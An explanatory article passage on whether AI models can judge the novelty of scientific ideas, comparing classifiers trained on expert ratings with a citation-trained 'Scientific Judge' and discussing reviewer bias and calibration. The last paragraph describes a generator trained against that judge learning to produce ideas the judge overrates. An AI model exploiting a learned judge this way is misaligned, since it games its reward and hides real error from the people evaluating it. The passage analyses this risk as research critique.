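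Even so, it scored too low to be a dependable judge. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't provide for their closed models. The model writes its justification after the classifier has chosen the level, so a persuasive explanation isn't evidence that the level is right.

Citations provide far more training data than expert ratings, but they measure something else. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Scientific Judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and year, rewarding it for picking the more cited paper. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, which were published after the training period, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%.

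Scientific Judge therefore predicts what a research community will use and cite. A convenient dataset can attract thousands of citations without containing a new idea, and an original paper in a small field may attract hardly any. In one published example, the model's reasoning was that a paper on optimisation algorithms would stay relevant longer than one on generating training data. That is a sensible argument about impact, but it doesn't show whether either paper was new. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes learning from the records institutions leave, without first writing down the criteria, but such records may also mix novelty with other qualities.

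### Does training only copy reviewers' tastes?

A judge trained on experts' ratings could learn their prejudices along with their knowledge. Bao and colleagues found that scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even after accounting for how novel, feasible and probable they considered them. An increase of 0.2 in similarity was associated with about 0.26 points more willingness on the nine-point scale. A judge trained on experts' answers to "Would you pursue this?" would probably learn to favour ideas close to those experts' own work.

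The same scientists rated those hypotheses as less novel, though. Training a judge on novelty ratings therefore wouldn't teach it this favouritism, but it might teach the opposite error, since experts may mark down an idea merely because it is familiar to them. Using experts with different backgrounds would help, and so would testing the judge against experts whose ratings weren't used in training.

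Calibration also requires keeping the questions separate, because willingness to adopt an idea depends only weakly on its novelty. Each additional point in the probability rating was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness, compared with 0.12 for novelty. A judge trained on overall preference would mostly learn which ideas seem likely to work.

Bao and colleagues' model seems to have learned something specific to novelty. A version trained only on novelty ratings picked the more novel hypothesis in 64% of biology pairs, but the more feasible one in only 45% and the more probable one in 49%. If it had just learned which ideas scientists like, it should have done better than chance on all three.

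The objection still holds for mistakes that most experts share, because neither training nor testing on their labels can reveal them. Tests that don't depend on expert opinion, such as those with disguised copies of published papers, can expose some of them.

Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker to propose several follow-up ideas to a paper and learn from the ones that Scientific Judge, another trained model, prefers. A generator trained this way can learn to produce the kinds of ideas that its judge overrates. The judge's error rates measured before this training would then be too low, so experts would have to label a new sample of the generator's ideas.
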